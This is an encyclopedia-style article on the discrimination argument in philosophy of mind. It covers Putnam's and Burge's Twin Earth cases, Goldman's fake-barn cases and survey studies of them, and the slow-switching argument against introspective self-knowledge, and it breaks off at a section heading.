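# The discrimination argument: whether one can know one's own thought without being able to tell it from a near-identical one

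## Water, twater and knowing what one thinks

The discrimination argument is an argument in the philosophy of mind that people do not always know by introspection alone what they are thinking. It starts from content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. If that view is right, two people could be alike in every inner respect and still think about different things, and neither could discover the difference by introspection. Philosophers have debated the argument since the late 1980s.

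When a person believes or hopes something, philosophers call that something the content of the belief or hope. The beliefs that snow is white and that grass is green are different because they have different contents, and whether each is true depends on its content.

### Twin Earth

The case for externalism began as a point about words. The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. Many philosophers had assumed that when someone understands a word, her state of mind determines its extension. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, attacked this assumption with a science fiction story he had told more briefly in an earlier paper (Putnam 1973).

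Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Many of its people speak what sounds like English. The liquid that fills its seas and falls as rain tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same there as it does at home. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

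In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam imagines Oscar, an ordinary English speaker on Earth at that time, and his counterpart on Twin Earth. However alike the two were, even in their feelings and the words that ran through their heads, Putnam argues that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, just as the two words do today. His slogan "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" sums up his conclusion that a speaker's state of mind does not by itself determine a word's extension.

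On Putnam's view, the word "water" in 1750 did not cover both liquids, even though nobody then could have refused to apply it to either. Someone who explains the word by pointing at a glass and saying "this is water" means that something counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff she and her neighbours generally call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, she takes the explanation back. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. An Englishman of 1750 who called a jug of XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake, though nobody around him could have caught it.

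The verdict depends on a fact about our own planet. If the stuff in Earth's lakes had turned out to be partly H2O and partly XYZ, "water" would have applied to both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out. The same article notes that the example is flawed because human bodies consist largely of water, so Oscar and his counterpart cannot be exact duplicates. Some of Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. In one, aluminium and molybdenum have swapped names and uses on Twin Earth, so pans there are made of molybdenum, which is rare here, and only a metallurgist could tell the difference. Another case involves no science fiction. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same, yet when he says "elm", the word still applies only to elms.

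### From the word to the thought

Putnam claimed only that Oscar and his counterpart differed in what their words meant, and allowed that their thoughts might be exactly alike. Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, extended the argument to thoughts. In *Other Bodies*, Burge (1982) retells the story with a man called Adam, who knows no chemistry, and Adam's counterpart on Twin Earth. He coins the word "twater" for the other liquid because English has none.

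Adam thinks to himself, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope," and the same words go through his counterpart's head. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. His counterpart, who has never seen water or heard of it from anyone who has, hopes that there is some twater within twenty miles. We report a hope or a belief with a "that" clause, and the sentence inside the clause gives the content. If the two men's sentences differ in meaning, it is hard to see how the hopes they express could have the same content. Their beliefs differ in content too, since Adam's belief that water is wet would be made true by a fact about water, and his counterpart's by a fact about twater.

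Burge takes care to block a less dramatic reading of the story, on which Adam and his counterpart share one content and merely apply it in two places, as two people do who each think "it is raining here". Suppose Alfred believes of the apple in front of him that it is wholesome. If someone had secretly replaced it with an identical-looking apple that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false instead of true. But Burge sees no reason to say that Alfred's mind would have been any different, because he would have been thinking the same thing about a different apple. "Water" would work the same way if, as Putnam had suggested, the word has a hidden element like "here" or "our", so that it means roughly the same liquid as the stuff around here.

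Burge replies that the English word "water", unlike "here", does not pick out something new whenever the speaker moves. An English speaker who had just landed on Twin Earth and called the contents of a lake "water" would be wrong. The word "water" in a report of Adam's hope also shows how Adam thinks of the liquid. If we replaced it with "H2O", or with a description such as "the liquid that covers most of the Earth", the report might become false, since Adam may never have thought of water in either way. The two men therefore differ in what they think, as well as in what surrounds them.

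*Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979) had already made a parallel case about social surroundings. In it, a patient with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction, so his belief was about arthritis all along and was false. Burge then supposes that the patient had lived exactly the same life, inwardly and physically, in a community whose doctors and dictionaries used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments. Burge argues that the patient would then have had no beliefs about arthritis. He would have had beliefs about the wider group, which later writers call "tharthritis", and what he told his doctor might well have been true.

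Such differences also occur outside thought experiments. British and American English swap the names of two salad greens, "chicory" and "endive". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes Peter Ludlow's case of a Briton and an American who cannot tell the leaves apart. Both say that chicory is delicious, and although they may be alike inside in every way that matters, they are praising different vegetables.

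### What externalism does and does not claim

Content externalism generalises from these cases. It holds that the content of many thoughts, though perhaps not all, depends partly on the thinker's relation to the things and people around her, so facts about her body and brain alone do not settle it. The relation may be indirect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, someone could come to think about water through contact with it, by learning of it from other people, or by theorising about it.

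The view allows thoughts to be inside the head, though it can easily sound as if it denies this. The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* repeats. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical patch caused by a lamp would not be sunburn. The sunburn is still on the skin. Similarly, Adam's thought can be an event in his head even though the lakes and taps he has lived among make it a thought about water.

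The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few philosophers now deny the view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists about a dozen who reject the reasoning behind it. Other internalists grant that the ordinary content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings, but hold that many thoughts also have a narrow content, which the thinker's intrinsic properties fully determine and which any exact duplicate of her would share. Adam could then easily know his narrow contents from the inside, but he would still not know whether he was thinking about water or twater.

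### The ordinary view of self-knowledge

Almost everyone takes for granted that we can know our own thoughts directly, and this counts against externalism. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) gives the example of thinking that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, and knowing at once that this is what you thought. To find out what somebody else thinks, you have to go by what she says and does. You don't consult such evidence to know your own thoughts, and often there is none, because a thought you have only just had has not yet affected your behaviour. Philosophers call this introspective knowledge, or armchair knowledge, because a person can have it without getting up to investigate the world.

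The ordinary view is more modest than the one usually credited to Descartes, on which a person can neither be wrong about her present state of mind nor fail to notice any part of it. Boghossian accepts that people deceive themselves about what they want, and that much goes on in a mind without its owner's knowledge. He defends the claim that we sometimes know our thoughts directly, which he considers too central to how we understand ourselves to give up. Intentional action, for example, seems to presuppose such knowledge.

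Two distinctions help clarify what this knowledge is about. The first is between a thought about the world and a thought about a thought. Adam's belief that water is wet is a first-order belief, and it would be false if water were not wet. His belief that he believes that water is wet is a second-order belief, and it is true as long as he has the first-order belief, whether or not water is wet. Adam may therefore be wrong about the world but right about his own mind, which is why people feel much safer judging "I am thinking that water is wet" than claiming that water is wet. The discrimination argument concerns only second-order judgements. It casts doubt on whether Adam knows that he is thinking about water, not on whether there is water in the glass.

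The other distinction is between content and attitude. Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, compares the belief that the water is boiling with the desire that the water be boiling, which have the same content but involve different attitudes. A second-order judgement ascribes both a content and an attitude, so it could be wrong about either. Someone who says "I hope that Jones gets the job" may be right that her state of mind concerns Jones and the job, but be deceiving herself in calling it hope rather than dread. Bar-On, in *Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, observes that common sense treats our knowledge of both as secure. I seem to know that it is water I want, and that I want it rather than merely think about it.

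Twin Earth raises a problem only for knowledge of content. Adam and his counterpart both hope, so if each judges that he is hoping, both are right about the attitude. Knowledge of attitudes has its own difficulties, which Gibbons thinks are greater and does not claim to solve, but they would exist even if externalism were false.

### The puzzle

Compatibilists hold that externalism and armchair knowledge of one's own thoughts can both be true, and incompatibilists deny this. Incompatibilists have two main arguments. The first is that a person who knew both externalism and her own thoughts from the armchair could deduce facts about her surroundings without looking at them, which seems absurd. This argument does not depend on whether she can tell her thoughts apart, and it has a large literature of its own. The second is the discrimination argument. In its full version, a thinker is moved between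 Earth and Twin Earth without realizing it.

Boghossian first states the worry in a form he considers too quick. To know that he is thinking about water, Adam would have to know that his thought involves the concept of water and not the concept of twater. That depends on which liquid he has been dealing with all his life. He cannot find that out by introspection, so he cannot know by introspection what he is thinking. This reasoning sets too high a standard for knowledge. A woman who looks at the coin in her hand can know that it is a dime without first ruling out counterfeits nearby. Knowledge may depend on favourable conditions that the knower need not check, and Burge relies on the same point about perception when he defends compatibilism. Burge also says that some judgements about one's own thoughts are made true by the act of judging.

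The comparison with the coin leaves something unexplained. Someone who doubts that a dime is genuine can take it to a bank. If Adam doubts whether his thought is about water, attending to it more closely won't help, because he would find the same images, feelings and inner words as his counterpart. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) compare knowing what one thinks with knowing that one is standing to the left of a table. Being to the left of a table also depends on how a person is related to things outside her, and we would be astonished if anyone could discover it by introspection alone. It is unclear why the relations that give a thought its content should be any easier to know from within.

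The problem does not come from externalism alone. Bar-On points out that something inside a person is not necessarily easy for her to know. An experienced diabetic may mistake a change in her blood pressure for a drop in her insulin. If we recognise our thoughts by inner marks, and those marks can mislead us, then we could mistake one thought for another whatever gives thoughts their content. Externalism sharpens the problem by providing a specific example of a thought that could be mistaken for one's own, and by explaining why no inner mark would distinguish the two.

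Gibbons uses himself as the example. He believes that water is wet, and he believes that he believes it. If he had grown up on Twin Earth, he would now claim just as confidently to know that he believes that twater is wet. He cannot tell by introspection which planet he grew up on, and the two beliefs feel the same. Gibbons therefore asks how he knows which of them he has.

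## The barn façades: when knowing requires telling things apart

Suppose the woman looking at her dime lives in a town where half the coins are counterfeits that she could not tell from real ones. Many philosophers would say that she does not know it is a dime, even if her own coin is genuine. The discrimination argument relies on judgments like this one. The best-known example is a story about barns in Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), which set out a theory of what it takes to know something by seeing it.

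### Henry's drive

Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming what he sees: a cow, a tractor, a silo, a barn. He has excellent eyesight and enough time to look, and the barn is real. Most of us would say he knows it is a barn.

Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché façades. From the road they look exactly like barns, but they have no back walls or interiors. Henry has not come across any yet, but if one had stood where the barn stands, he would have taken it for a barn. Goldman expected readers who learned this to be strongly inclined to take back the claim that Henry knows.

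It is not obvious why the façades should matter. Henry's belief is true in both versions of the story and he has the same evidence for it, so on the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief, he knows in both or in neither. Goldman had earlier proposed that a person knows a fact only if that fact causes her belief, but the barn causes Henry's belief whatever stands further down the road. Peter Unger had suggested that a person knows something only if it is no accident that she is right. That seems to fit the case, though Goldman thought the idea of an accident itself needed explaining. Other philosophers required a justification that no further truth would undermine. The truth about the façades would undermine Henry's justification, but some truth would undermine the justification for almost any belief, so on this view people would know very little.

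Goldman proposed instead that a person knows something only if she can distinguish the actual situation, in which it is true, from every relevant possible situation in which it is false. This is the discrimination condition. From the road, Henry cannot tell a barn from a façade. In an ordinary district he can still know that he is looking at a barn, because the possibility that it is a façade is not a relevant alternative, meaning one he must be able to exclude to know. He can ignore it, as he can ignore the possibility that he is dreaming. In the district full of façades, the possibility that he is looking at a façade is relevant, and he does not know because he cannot exclude it.

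The condition does not require Henry to check for façades, or even to have a reason to think there are none. Goldman was moving away from the idea that a knower must be able to justify her beliefs with reasons available to her. He pointed out that people naturally say an electric-eye door "knows" someone is coming, though it would be odd to say the door has good reasons for thinking so. The door has a mechanism that responds differently when somebody is there. Goldman held that a belief is knowledge when a suitably reliable process produced it, a kind of view called reliabilism. So the woman with the dime knows what she is holding, provided she lives in an ordinary town.

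### The twins and the wolf

Goldman's other main case involves twins. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her to be Judy. She has an identical twin, Trudy, and it is a relevant possibility that the woman is Trudy. If Sam regularly gets the twins right, he can somehow tell them apart, even if he can't say how, and we would agree that he knows it is Judy. If he often confuses them, he was just lucky this time. For Goldman, the crucial question is what Sam would have believed if the woman had been Trudy.

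This suggests a simple test. Someone with a true belief based on perception knows it to be true as long as there is no relevant alternative in which it would be false and she would still believe it. Goldman rejected this test as too strict. Suppose that Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and Oscar tends to mistake them for dogs, so if the animal had been a wolf, he would still have believed that it was a dog. But it would be absurd to conclude that he can't recognise a dachshund as a dog.

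A wolf would have led Oscar to the same belief, but it would have looked very different to him. Goldman therefore counted only alternatives that are "perceptual equivalents" of the actual situation, those that would give the person an experience matching the actual one in every respect that influences the belief. Trudy's eyebrows may have a slightly different shape from Judy's, but the difference does not help Sam if he pays no attention to eyebrows. The twins' mother might see two quite different faces, so equivalence depends on who is looking and can change with practice.

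In its final form, Goldman's requirement is that there be no relevant alternative in which the person's belief is false but an equivalent experience would still lead her to hold it. He did not think meeting this requirement was always enough for knowledge. Suppose a blow to the head leaves Sam disposed to identify Judy by a mole over her left eye, which she happens to develop the same day. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubted that he knows which is which, because he acquired the ability by a fluke.

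### Four conditions that Henry seems to fail

Henry's case also seems to support several other conditions on knowledge, which are easy to confuse with Goldman's. Tracking, a term Robert Nozick made famous in the 1980s, concerns whether the thinker would still hold her belief if it were false. Safety concerns how easily she could have been wrong. Process reliability concerns how often her way of forming beliefs produces true ones.

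Below, *p* is what the thinker believes, and B(*p*) means that she believes it by the method she actually uses. The actual situation is *a*. R is the set of relevant alternatives, in all of which *p* is false, and N is the set of situations that could easily have come about, including *a*. The sign ≁ means that she can tell two situations apart, and □→ means "if the first were true, the second would be true". T and F are the numbers of true and false beliefs that her method yields, and *t* is whatever success rate knowledge requires.

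| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | She can tell the actual situation from every relevant alternative. | For every *w* in R: *w* ≁ *a* |
| Tracking | If *p* were false, she would not believe it. | ¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*) |
| Safety | She could not easily have believed *p* falsely by the same method. | For every *w* in N: if B(*p*) in *w*, then *p* in *w* |
| Process reliability | Her method yields true beliefs often enough. | T / (T + F) ≥ *t* |

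Suppose ten things that look like barns stand along Henry's road. One is a real barn and nine are façades. Henry could just as easily have come to any of them first, and he would have called any of them a barn. Let *p* be the thought that there is a barn in front of him.

There are nine relevant alternatives, one for each façade, and Henry cannot tell any of them from his actual situation. Just one would be enough for him to fail the discrimination condition. He also fails the tracking condition if he would have been looking at a façade had there been no barn in front of him, because he would still have believed that it was a barn. He fails the safety condition because he believes *p* in all ten situations that could easily have come about and is wrong in nine of them. His method of judging a thing by its look from the road succeeds 1 time in 10, which is too low for any plausible threshold.

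The four conditions agree here only because of how the example is set up. Suppose the farmer would have left the site empty if the barn had burned down. Without the barn, Henry would have seen grass and not believed there was a barn in front of him. He would then satisfy the tracking condition, even with nine façades around the next bend.

Henry's success rate depends on where we count. If the rest of the country has 990 barns and no façades, he would be right about 991 of the country's 1,000 barn-like things, or 99.1%, using the same method. It is hard to say whether that method is "judging barns by their look" or "judging barns by their look in this district", a difficulty that critics of reliabilism call the generality problem.

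The proportion of façades also matters. In a district with 999 barns and one façade, Henry's method would be right 99.9% of the time, which most people would call reliable. He still couldn't tell a barn from the façade, so he would fail the discrimination condition if the façade counted as a relevant alternative. His belief would be safe unless a one-in-a-thousand chance of error means that he could easily have been wrong.

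The case of Oscar's dachshund shows that discrimination and tracking are different. If the animal had not been a dog, it might well have been a wolf, and Oscar would still have believed that it was a dog. He therefore fails the tracking condition, unless we say that he recognises dachshunds by one method and misjudges wolves by another. But he can easily tell the sight of a dachshund from the sight of a wolf.

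### Why façades matter in one district and not in another

Even in a district without façades, somebody could have put one where Henry sees a barn. According to Goldman, having façades nearby makes this possibility relevant, or at least makes us consider it relevant, and he did not settle which. He asked what we should say if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single façade had once stood in Sweden and no longer existed, but he gave no rule for deciding.

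One view is that Henry's circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant. The meaning of "know" would then include rules for identifying them, and anyone who left out the façades when they were relevant would be making a mistake about Henry. The other view is that speakers have habits in choosing alternatives but no such rules to follow, so a sceptic and her opponent may simply have different alternatives in mind. Goldman was attracted to the second view but officially stayed neutral.

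He did describe some of the habits. People are more likely to treat an alternative as relevant if it was likely to occur, or if it closely resembles what happened. Both points apply to Henry. On a road with nine façades and one barn, he was nine times as likely to come to a façade first, and looking at one would have differed from his actual situation only in where he was on the road. Neither point applies if all the façades are in Sweden.

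An unusual feature of the actual situation can have the same effect. Goldman discusses someone in a dark room who correctly believes that a candle is ahead of him, but who sees it only via mirrors he doesn't know about. We would not say that he knows where the candle is. Because there really are mirrors in the room, we take seriously the possibility that the candle is behind him and the mirrors make it appear to be ahead. In an ordinary room, that possibility would seem far-fetched.

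Which alternatives are relevant also depends partly on what the speaker has been thinking about. A student who has just come from a class on Descartes's evil demon may take seriously an alternative that would not have occurred to her an hour before. This complicates any argument that rests on a thought experiment, since telling the story may be what makes the alternative seem relevant, as it may for readers of an article about Twin Earth.

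### Do people agree about Henry?

Goldman relied on his readers' reactions, and for decades other philosophers treated the verdict on Henry almost as a fact that any theory of knowledge had to explain. When researchers began asking people outside philosophy, many disagreed with the verdict.

Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, gave short questionnaires to 234 people on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York City parks. In their version, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a farming area, and the townspeople have put up house façades to keep tourists coming. A driver called Gerald points out a cow and then a house to his son, and the house is one of the real ones. Participants answered either "Does Gerald know he saw a house?" or the same question about the cow, on a scale from 0 ("Doesn't Know")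 to 6 ("Knows").

After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the story, 169 remained. The average rating for the house was 4.11 when Gerald had not yet passed any façades and 4.51 when he had already passed many. For the cow, the averages were 5.05 and 5.19. People were somewhat less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house than about the cow, but on average they still leaned towards saying that he did. The ratings for the house were widely spread. Participants over 30 gave it an average of only 3.64, while younger ones rated the house and the cow almost the same.

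The age difference did not reappear in *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation* (Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm, 2021). The researchers gave Gerald's story to American internet users, most of whom also saw a picture of the scene, and asked them, yes or no, whether Gerald knew he had seen a real house. Of the 348 who passed the comprehension checks, 65.8% said yes. The figure was the same for the younger and older halves of the sample. It was 72.2% for women and 59.8% for men, a difference the researchers could not explain.

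Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015), in *Knowledge and Luck*, ran another experiment, using animals in place of buildings. They told 135 people about Darrel, an ecologist who sees a red speckled ground squirrel through his binoculars and notes it in his journal. Participants chose whether Darrel "knows" or "only believes" that there is at least one such squirrel in the area. When the story had no look-alikes, 81% chose "knows". When look-alike prairie dogs had invaded the area but Darrel was in fact looking at a squirrel, 67% did. When he was looking at a prairie dog, only 16% did. The drop from 81% to 67% was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that people do not think a threat of this kind destroys knowledge if it does not materialize.

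That conclusion was too strong for such a small sample. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with 4,724 people in 19 regions, using Darrel's story and two others. Look-alikes do seem to make people a little less willing to say that someone knows something. The odds that participants said the character knew were 1.86 times as high in the plain cases as in the cases with look-alikes. The effect was smallest in Darrel's story, about the same size as the one Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw had found but could not distinguish from chance.

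The larger study also casts doubt on the idea that most people everywhere would say Henry knows. About 43% of its participants denied knowledge even in the plain cases. Combined with the odds, this suggests that only around 40% granted it when there were look-alikes. But most of those who denied it would probably have done so without the look-alikes too, so their answers give Goldman's view little support.

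Turri (2017), in *Knowledge attributions in iterated fake barn cases*, found that people still tended to say that a character like Henry had knowledge when he identified the real thing, even if he had already been fooled by several fakes. This is awkward for Goldman's treatment of the twins too, since he thought Sam's frequent mistakes showed that Sam did not know it was Judy when he saw her.

It is less clear what people mean when they say that Gerald knows. Bergenholtz and colleagues also asked 225 of their participants whether Gerald knew that he had seen *more than one* real house. He had seen only one, so he could not have known this in the philosophical sense of "know", in which nobody can know something false. Of the 145 who had said that Gerald knew about the real house, 41.4% said that he knew this as well. That leaves 85 people, or 38% of the 225, who said that he knew about the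 real house and did not also say that he knew a falsehood. The other 60 may have been describing how things looked to Gerald, or may have meant only that he had every right to be confident.

People's answers also depend on what they have just read. Colaço and colleagues describe an experiment by J. C. Wright in which most participants granted knowledge in a barn case after reading an unclear case, but only a minority did so after reading a clear one. Philosophers also disagree. William Lycan thinks Henry does know, and Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne have argued that the concept of knowledge never supported a stable verdict that he doesn't.

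Ernest Sosa has tried to accommodate both reactions by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. On his view, Henry has "animal" knowledge, which requires only that he be right through his own competence, but lacks "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a competent grasp of how he came to be right. Hilary Kornblith objects that Sosa has no good reason to treat the two grades differently here, and that Henry should have both or neither. *Kornblith versus Sosa on grades of knowledge* defends Sosa against this objection.

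### Borrowing the premise

The discrimination argument applies Goldman's condition to thoughts. Its first premise is that a person knows what she is thinking only if she can tell her situation from every relevant alternative in which she is thinking something else. Given the surveys, an incompatibilist needs some reason beyond the Henry case to think that knowledge requires discrimination. The surveys do not refute the premise, however, since ordinary speakers may use "know" loosely and their answers are unstable.

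She also has to explain why a condition on perceptual knowledge should apply to introspection. Goldman stated the condition in general terms but worked it out in detail only for perceptual knowledge of physical objects. Philosophers disagree about whether introspection works anything like perception.

Readers who are sure that Henry does not know can explain why in four ways. The reason may be that he cannot tell a barn from a façade, that he would have believed there was a barn even if there had not been one, that he could so easily have been wrong, or that his method is mostly wrong in that district. Henry's case doesn't show which explanation is right, because his inability to tell the two apart is what exposes him to error. If a façade stood in the barn's place, he would hold the same belief, and it would be false.

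A belief about one's own thought may not behave like this. If the belief changed whenever the thought did, a person might be unable to tell two of her thoughts apart and yet never be wrong about either. She would fail Goldman's first version of the discrimination condition but not his final version, which excludes knowledge only where the same belief would have been false. An incompatibilist therefore needs the first version, which Goldman later refined.

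Incompatibilists must also show that the alternative is relevant. *Externalist Internalism* (Bartholain 2023) defends the discrimination argument against opponents who say it is unsound and others who say the conditions it describes have no bearing on people like us. For someone who has spent her whole life on Earth, the possibility that she is thinking about twater seems as remote as a façade in Sweden, so incompatibilists usually describe someone who has lived on both planets.

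## The traveller moved between Earth and Twin Earth: the argument stated

Burge described such a traveller in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), where he defends compatibilism. Suppose Twin Earth exists and someone secretly moves a woman back and forth between it and Earth, leaving her on each planet long enough to pick up the local concepts. Philosophers call this slow switching. She never notices, because the houses and streets look the same and the liquid in the taps tastes the same. The same words go through her head with the same feelings whether she is thinking that water is wet or that twater is wet. In a passage quoted in *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'*, Burge grants that such a person "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

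The stays have to be long, because a weekend on Twin Earth would give the traveller some false beliefs about the local liquid but no new kind of thought. Gibbons imagines being carried to Twin Earth in his sleep. The next morning he points to some XYZ and says "That's water", which is false because his word and his thought are still about H2O. After several years of drinking XYZ and talking to people who call it "water", he has the concept of twater, and the same remark is true.

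Stubbs (2021), in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge*, calls the traveller Slow-Switching Sally and suggests that she might spend seven months on Earth and the next eighteen on Twin Earth. Suppose this pattern repeats, her concept takes three months to change after each move, and the new concept replaces the old one. During those three months, she is wrong whenever she calls the liquid in front of her "water". Over each 25-month cycle, her "water" thoughts are about water for 7 months (28% of the time) and about twater for the other 18, but as far as she can tell, she has been thinking about one liquid all her life.

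### Inference, observation or nothing

Burge raised the case as a difficulty he thought he could answer. In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian made it part of a larger argument that nobody can explain how we know our own thoughts. He considers whether a person might infer what she is thinking from her other beliefs, observe it inwardly, or know it without relying on any evidence.

Boghossian's main argument against inference assumes that a belief is justified only if the believer knows her reasons for it. Suppose someone infers from another belief that she believes it will rain. To be justified, she must know that she holds that other belief. If she knows this by inference too, she must know that she holds some further belief, and so on without end. Reliabilists would reject the assumption. The lecture notes *Boghossian’s argument that self-knowledge can be justified by neither inference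 nor introspection* (2004) point out that, even if the assumption is right, the argument does not rule out people inferring some of what they know about themselves.

Inner observation is a more natural explanation. Someone thinks "If she says that one more time, I'm leaving", and seems to notice the thought as it occurs. Boghossian objects that nobody can tell how a thing is related to other things just by inspecting it. A coin is a dime because of its place in an economy, and we can recognise dimes at a glance only because the mint stamps the value on them. Boghossian imagines a currency in which all the coins look alike and each is worth five or ten cents depending on which mint struck it. However closely you looked at one of these coins, you could not tell what it was worth. If externalism is true, the content of a thought depends on the thinker's dealings with H2O or XYZ much as the value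 of such a coin depends on its mint, and nothing in the thought itself shows which substance was involved.

The lecture notes list weight as a possible counterexample. An object's weight depends on the planet it is on, but we seem to feel that weight when we pick the object up. The example may not help much with thoughts, because someone who lifts a stone feels the planet's pull, whereas introspection does not seem to put anyone in contact with the lakes that gave her thoughts their content.

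Boghossian does not think that giving up externalism would solve the problem. Many internalists hold that a thought is about water rather than gin because of its role in the thinker's reasoning and behaviour. That role consists of what the thought tends to cause, and Boghossian argues, following Hume, that we cannot discover what something causes by inspecting it at a single moment.

The remaining possibility is that we know our thoughts without evidence. Some judgements need none. For example, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone thinks it. Burge's account of self-knowledge is similar, because it relies on judgements about one's present thoughts that are true because one makes them. Boghossian doubts that self-knowledge in general could work this way. People can pay more or less attention to their thoughts, adults report them better than children do, and everyone sometimes gets them wrong.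 He thinks this is easier to understand if knowing one's thoughts is an achievement that depends on having the right evidence. He also argues that if a traveller forgets nothing but cannot say tomorrow what she is thinking today, she does not know it today.

Boghossian calls his result a paradox and does not conclude that people are ignorant of their own minds. He says he is confident that one of the three options will work, although he cannot say which.

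Boghossian uses slow switching to make the case against inner observation precise. His traveller, S, is on Twin Earth and has a thought he would express as "I have arthritis". The local doctors use the word for a wider group of ailments, so S is thinking that he has tharthritis. Because of his travels, the possibility that he is thinking about arthritis instead is relevant. Boghossian says this is so even though S is unaware of it, just as counterfeit coins in a town matter even to a visitor who has not heard of them. To know what he is thinking, S would have to exclude the possibility that his thought is about arthritis, and he could do that only by reasoning from facts about his surroundings that he does not know.

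### The premises

Bartholain sets out the argument in three numbered premises. With the last two in reverse order and water as the example, they are:

1. A thinker knows by introspection what she is thinking only if she can tell her situation, by introspection, from every relevant alternative in which she is thinking something else.
2. A thinker cannot tell by introspection a situation in which she is thinking that water is wet from one in which she is thinking that twater is wet.
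3. For a slowly switched thinker who is thinking that water is wet, a situation in which she is thinking that twater is wet instead is a relevant alternative.

**Conclusion.** A slowly switched thinker who is thinking that water is wet does not know by introspection that she is thinking that.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Let K stand for "she knows by introspection that she is thinking that water is wet", and let *t* be a situation in which she is thinking that twater is wet. As in the table of conditions on knowledge, *a* is her actual situation, R is the set of relevant alternatives and ≁ means that she can tell two situations apart, here by introspection. The premises then become:

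1. K → for every *w* in R: *w* ≁ *a*
2. not (*t* ≁ *a*)
3. *t* is in R

By premises 2 and 3, R contains a situation she cannot tell from her own. By premise 1, R would contain no such situation if she had the knowledge, so she lacks that knowledge. The argument works only if "tell apart" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2.

Premise 3 depends on externalism, although none of the premises mentions it. If Sally's inner state settled what she was thinking, she would have had the same thought wherever she was. So if the argument is sound, externalism implies that a slowly switched thinker lacks this knowledge.

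The conclusion applies only to thinkers who are moved between Earth and Twin Earth. Gibbons observes that Boghossian's argument is meant to show that, if externalism is true, our knowledge of our own thoughts depends more on our surroundings than we may have believed, not that everyone would lack such knowledge. That would still be strange, because someone could take away Sally's knowledge of her own thoughts by moving her in her sleep a few times over the years, and nothing would ever seem different to her.

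*Self-knowledge, Discriminability, and Demonstrative Thoughts* (Yi 2020) gives a shorter version that applies to everyone. Its first premise is that if externalism is true, we cannot discriminate a priori (without investigating the world) our present thought content from "any relevant alternative thought content". The second is that if we cannot do this, we do not know a priori what we are thinking. It follows that if externalism is true, we do not know a priori what we are thinking.

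This version is valid too, but the word "any" makes its first premise ambiguous. If the premise means that we cannot tell our thought from any of the relevant alternatives at all, it is false, since people on Earth can normally tell a thought about water from one about gin or petroleum, as Yi accepts. It has to mean that there is at least one relevant alternative that we cannot tell from our thought. For most people it is hard to say what that alternative would be, since twater, as Yi agrees, is irrelevant to anyone in normal circumstances. Yi, like others, brings in the traveller at this point, but the traveller's case supports only a conclusion about the traveller. The longer version is better because it separates what is true of every thinker (premise 2) from what is true only of travellers (premise 3), and its conclusion is limited to what the story can support.

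### Which premise to deny

Most of the best-known replies reject premise 1, holding that the traveller knows what she is thinking even if she could not tell it from the alternatives. Bartholain calls this the "Even-if-strategy". Burge and Gibbons both reply this way. Yi also rejects premise 1, but only for one type of thought. Someone might see a thing streak across the sky and think "That moves fast" without identifying it as a plane, a bird or anything else. She cannot have misidentified it, because she has not identified it at all. Yi argues that she can know what she is thinking without being able to tell it from a thought about another, identical-looking thing.

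Anyone who defends premise 1 has to accept, surprisingly, that a true belief can be infallible without being knowledge. When Sally judges on Earth that she is thinking that water is wet, she is right. If she had been on Twin Earth long enough, she would have judged instead that she was thinking that twater is wet, and she would have been right about that too. Stubbs points out that defenders of the argument concede all this, and so in effect hold that infallible true belief can fall short of knowledge. Henry's belief about the barn was not infallible, because he could easily have been wrong.

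Few philosophers deny premise 3 as a claim about the traveller, since the story was designed to make it true. Ted Warfield accepts it and denies that her situation has any bearing on people who have never left Earth. But the premise is less obvious than it looks, because moving between planets changes her thoughts only slowly. Henry could have been looking at a façade if he had driven a little faster. If Sally's captors had moved her last night, however, she would still be thinking about water this morning. For her to be thinking about twater now, they would have had to move her months ago. Whether that could easily have happened depends on how they plan the journeys. It could if they toss a coin every month, but it begins to look remote if they have kept to the same timetable for decades. Someone telling the story can secure the premise by including the coin toss, but saying only that Sally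 has lived on both planets is not enough.

Premise 2 is the hardest of the three to state precisely, though it can seem too obvious to deny because the two thoughts feel exactly alike.

### What it means to be unable to tell two thoughts apart

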